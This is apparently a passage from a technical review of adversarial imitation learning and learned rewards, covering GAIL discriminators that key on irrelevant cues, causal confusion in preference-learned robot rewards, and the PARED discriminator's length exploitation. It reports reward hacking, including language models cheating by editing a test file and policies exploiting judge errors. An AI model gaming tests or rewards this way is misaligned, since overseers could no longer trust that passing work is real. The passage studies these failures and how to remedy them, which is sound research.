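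The problem gets worse as the learner improves. If the relevant features $x$ and the irrelevant features $z$ are independent, the density ratio is a product, $u=u_x u_z$. A good learner brings $u_x$ close to 1, which leaves only the difference in $z$. The robot can't remove that difference because it can't change where the blocks start.

GAIL's reward, $\log(1+u)$, then becomes nearly flat. Suppose $u_x$ is 2 for a good action and 0.5 for a poor one. With no irrelevant cue ($u_z=1$), the rewards are 1.099 and 0.405. If a cue identifies the samples as the learner's, with $u_z=0.001$, the rewards fall to 0.0020 and 0.0005. In theory, AIRL's reward, $\log u$, would keep the full difference of 1.386 between the two actions, but training does little to improve a network's estimate of $u_x$ once the network can separate the samples by $z$.

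General regularisation doesn't solve this. The discriminator must detect the red block's position to be useful, and limiting its capacity doesn't determine which blocks it ignores. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. Strong regularisation could even make the problem worse if the irrelevant cue is easier to learn.

TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of each episode, before either the human or the robot has done anything relevant. A discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the learner's only by irrelevant cues. Whenever it classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, so it unlearns the cues. TRAIL also ends an episode early once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for 10 steps. The learner's data then contain few successes, so reaching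 the goal still distinguishes the expert from the learner.

TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks and reached expert level on four equally hard or harder tasks, including stacking and insertion. It still needed random changes to the images' brightness, colour and framing during training; without them, it scored about 10 with the extra blocks. Its main limitation is that early frames don't show cues that appear later, such as a human operator's pauses.

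*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) relies instead on demonstrations from several sources, which researchers often pool anyway. A cue that identifies the expert in one source but not in another is probably irrelevant. The method can't remove an irrelevant cue that all the sources share.

### Accurate rewards that fail when optimised

Causal confusion means that a model relies on a correlation in its training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when the model is a learned reward.

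Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in simulated robots. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, not from demonstrations, and computed the comparisons from a known true reward, so the labels were correct. Each reward had 52,326 comparisons to learn from. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

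| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned return: policy from learned reward | Learned return: policy from true reward | Success: policy from learned reward | Success: policy from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1.3% | 97.0% |

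In every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy than for the better one, so reinforcement learning had worked and the error was in the reward.

In the feeding task's training data, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth ranked trajectories much as the distance did. The learned reward used the signed difference, and the policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success. Under the learned policy, the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any training example, which made this small effect dominate the reward.

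Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy but not the feeding policy, because the feeding reward depended in the wrong way on an input that the task needs. Leaving relevant information about the food out of the reward model reduced feeding success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

Using a larger reward model did not prevent exploitation either. In one comparison, the larger model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data, but further from it on the states that the policy reached. Accuracy on held-out data also predicted policy quality poorly, and some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

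These rewards were learned from preferences, so the results apply to IRL only by analogy. The training trajectories ranged from expert to completely random behaviour, which is broader coverage than demonstrations alone would give. GAIL, however, keeps adding the learner's own behaviour to its data. Tien and colleagues tried something similar, adding new trajectories with correct comparisons over 50 rounds, and the policies remained poor. They describe the test as preliminary, and each round added only 10 trajectories, but it suggests that refitting a reward doesn't always fix it.

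### PARED: a discriminator with eight inputs

It is usually hard to tell what a neural discriminator has learned. Wiliński and colleagues built a much simpler one for language models. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five are topic shares estimated by a topic model, and the last is the answer's length in tokens divided by 2,048.

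The discriminator is a logistic regression,

$$D(z)=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot P_2(z)+b\bigr),$$

where $z$ holds the eight features and $P_2(z)$ adds their squares and pairwise products, for 44 terms in all. The policy's reward is $\log D(z)$, with a small KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. If the expert and the learner have the same average for each of the 44 terms, the best discriminator of this form outputs 1/2 everywhere. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with a classifier choosing the weights.

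The demonstrations were 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1 to chat prompts, half for adults and half for children. A single model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer both audiences, and each audience had its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues compared two ways of training:

- With a frozen reward, they fitted the discriminator once, against the initial model's answers.
- With a refitted reward, they fitted it again for every new batch after a short warm-up. Half the weight went to the original data and half to answers from the last 30 steps, with newer ones counting more.

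Both runs began from a model already trained on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning. Under the frozen reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The refitted reward kept the average near 648.

The frozen discriminator also came to score the learner's answers higher than the expert's. AUC is the probability that a random expert answer scores higher than a random learner answer, so random scoring gives 0.5. It fell to 0.076 with the frozen reward and stayed near 0.54 with refitting.

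The discriminator's weights show how this happened. For adults, the weight on length was 2.57 and the weight on its square was 2.75. Lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the sum of these two terms by 2.36, which multiplies the estimated odds that the answer came from the expert by about 11. Products of length with other features change the exact figure, but the policy could clearly raise its reward by writing longer answers.

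The strong starting point probably made this worse. After SFT, the AUC was only 0.52 at the start of the refitted run, so a discriminator had almost no real differences to learn, and its weights may have reflected chance patterns in the data. When training started from the original chat model, the initial AUC was 0.83, and the frozen reward did not cause the same growth in length. Something similar happened with the robot arms, where a better learner left the discriminator with only irrelevant cues.

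A separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the original chat model's. The win rates, leaving out ties, were:

| Starting model | Discriminator's features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After SFT | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original chat model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original chat model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

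SFT alone won 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward with length made the model considerably worse. Without length, the frozen and refitted rewards performed almost equally well, so removing that input was about as effective as refitting the reward after SFT. The scores with and without length come from separate evaluations, so comparisons between them are less exact.

An AUC near 0.5 also doesn't mean that the learner matches the expert. During the refitted run after SFT, a broader measure of the distance between the learner's and expert's feature distributions rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, so closer matching of all the features can't explain the higher win rate. The results depend on a single judge, and the reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

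PARED's advantage didn't hold for every model. After SFT, training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave a win rate of 73.8%, well below PARED's. With Gemma 3-4B as the learner, the same reward gave a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED.

### Comparing the remedies

Refitting the reward corrects a shortcut only after the policy has started to use it. In an experiment where models could cheat by editing a test file, Damani and colleagues saw cheating rise around step 30 and then fall back to almost nothing. They suspect that cheating became common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as a sign that the model had produced the output.

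Detecting a cheat helps only if it removes the reward for cheating. Adding the discriminator's output to the test result still let a detected cheat earn the reward for passing, whereas multiplying the two brought the cheat's reward close to zero.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy's probabilities move, but a harmful change can be small by this measure. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers, and training makes it cheat every time without changing how it cheats. The KL divergence from the original model is $\log(1/0.1)=2.3$ per answer. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the largest that Damani and colleagues tested, the penalty is only 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1. A much heavier penalty would also limit useful learning.

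Tien and colleagues had even less success with a KL penalty. They estimated the divergence with a discriminator that they trained in advance and then froze, so the policy exploited the penalty as well as the reward, and performance got worse. With language models, developers can avoid this weakness by computing the penalty from the probabilities given by the model being trained and the reference model.

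Keeping old samples stops the policy from cycling back to earlier exploits, and Cai and colleagues found that no other part of RARO mattered more for accuracy. But keeping old samples is not enough to make a reward useful. In one version of their robot experiment, Zhu and Wang kept the last four batches, and the success rate ended where it started, at 26.2%.

Restricting a learned reward's inputs prevents a shortcut if the designer can predict it, but also limits what the learner can imitate. PARED's discriminator can reward a clear explanation only through the eight numbers it receives. Similarly, a feeding reward without information about the food can't discourage spilling it.

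Inspecting the reward's weights works best when combined with observing the policy's behaviour. A positive weight on length isn't a fault if the expert's answers are longer, and Wiliński and colleagues identified exploitation only by considering the weights together with the growing length of the answers and the reversed ranking. A perfect imitator should score about the same as the expert, so an AUC well below 0.5 is a warning sign. This check is easy to compute and also works for large discriminators.

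A more accurate fixed reward can also be optimised further before the policy exploits its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with fixed language-model judges that checked answers against lists of criteria. One judge agreed with a reference panel in 76–82% of cases. Its rewards rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. With a judge that agreed 92% of the time, the rewards stayed close to the panel's scores. This result fits Fluri and colleagues' theorem that a small enough reward error is safe, although the judges were not discriminators.

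### What refitting leaves behind

As with GAIL, the last refitted reward may work poorly for training a new policy. PARED's final discriminator, for example, was never trained on most of the behaviour that a new policy would try.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points, in small tabular environments and in continuous control. They call it a relearning failure when the new policy doesn't learn the intended behaviour. Much earlier work had measured only how well a policy did when it trained alongside the reward, which doesn't test whether the reward describes that behaviour.

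A fixed reward is safer for choosing among answers than for training. Wiliński and colleagues used PARED's discriminator to pick the best of 16 answers from an unchanged model, and the chosen answer beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. The gain is modest, but the risk is also small because picking one of 16 samples can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely, a limit that long training doesn't have.

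Refitting also can't correct faults in the demonstrations, and may teach them to the model. In the test-file experiment, the cheating rate was 10% in the demonstrations and 1% for the trained model. If those rates are the same for every prompt, the ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer $0.10/(0.10+0.01)=0.91$ and an honest one $0.90/(0.90+0.99)=0.48$. Both kinds of answer can pass the flawed test, so cheating would earn nearly twice as much reward, and training would push the model to cheat more until it matched the rate in the demonstrations. The observed rate may have stayed low only because the real discriminator was less accurate than the ideal one. Removing the cheating examples from the demonstrations would avoid the problem, if someone noticed them.
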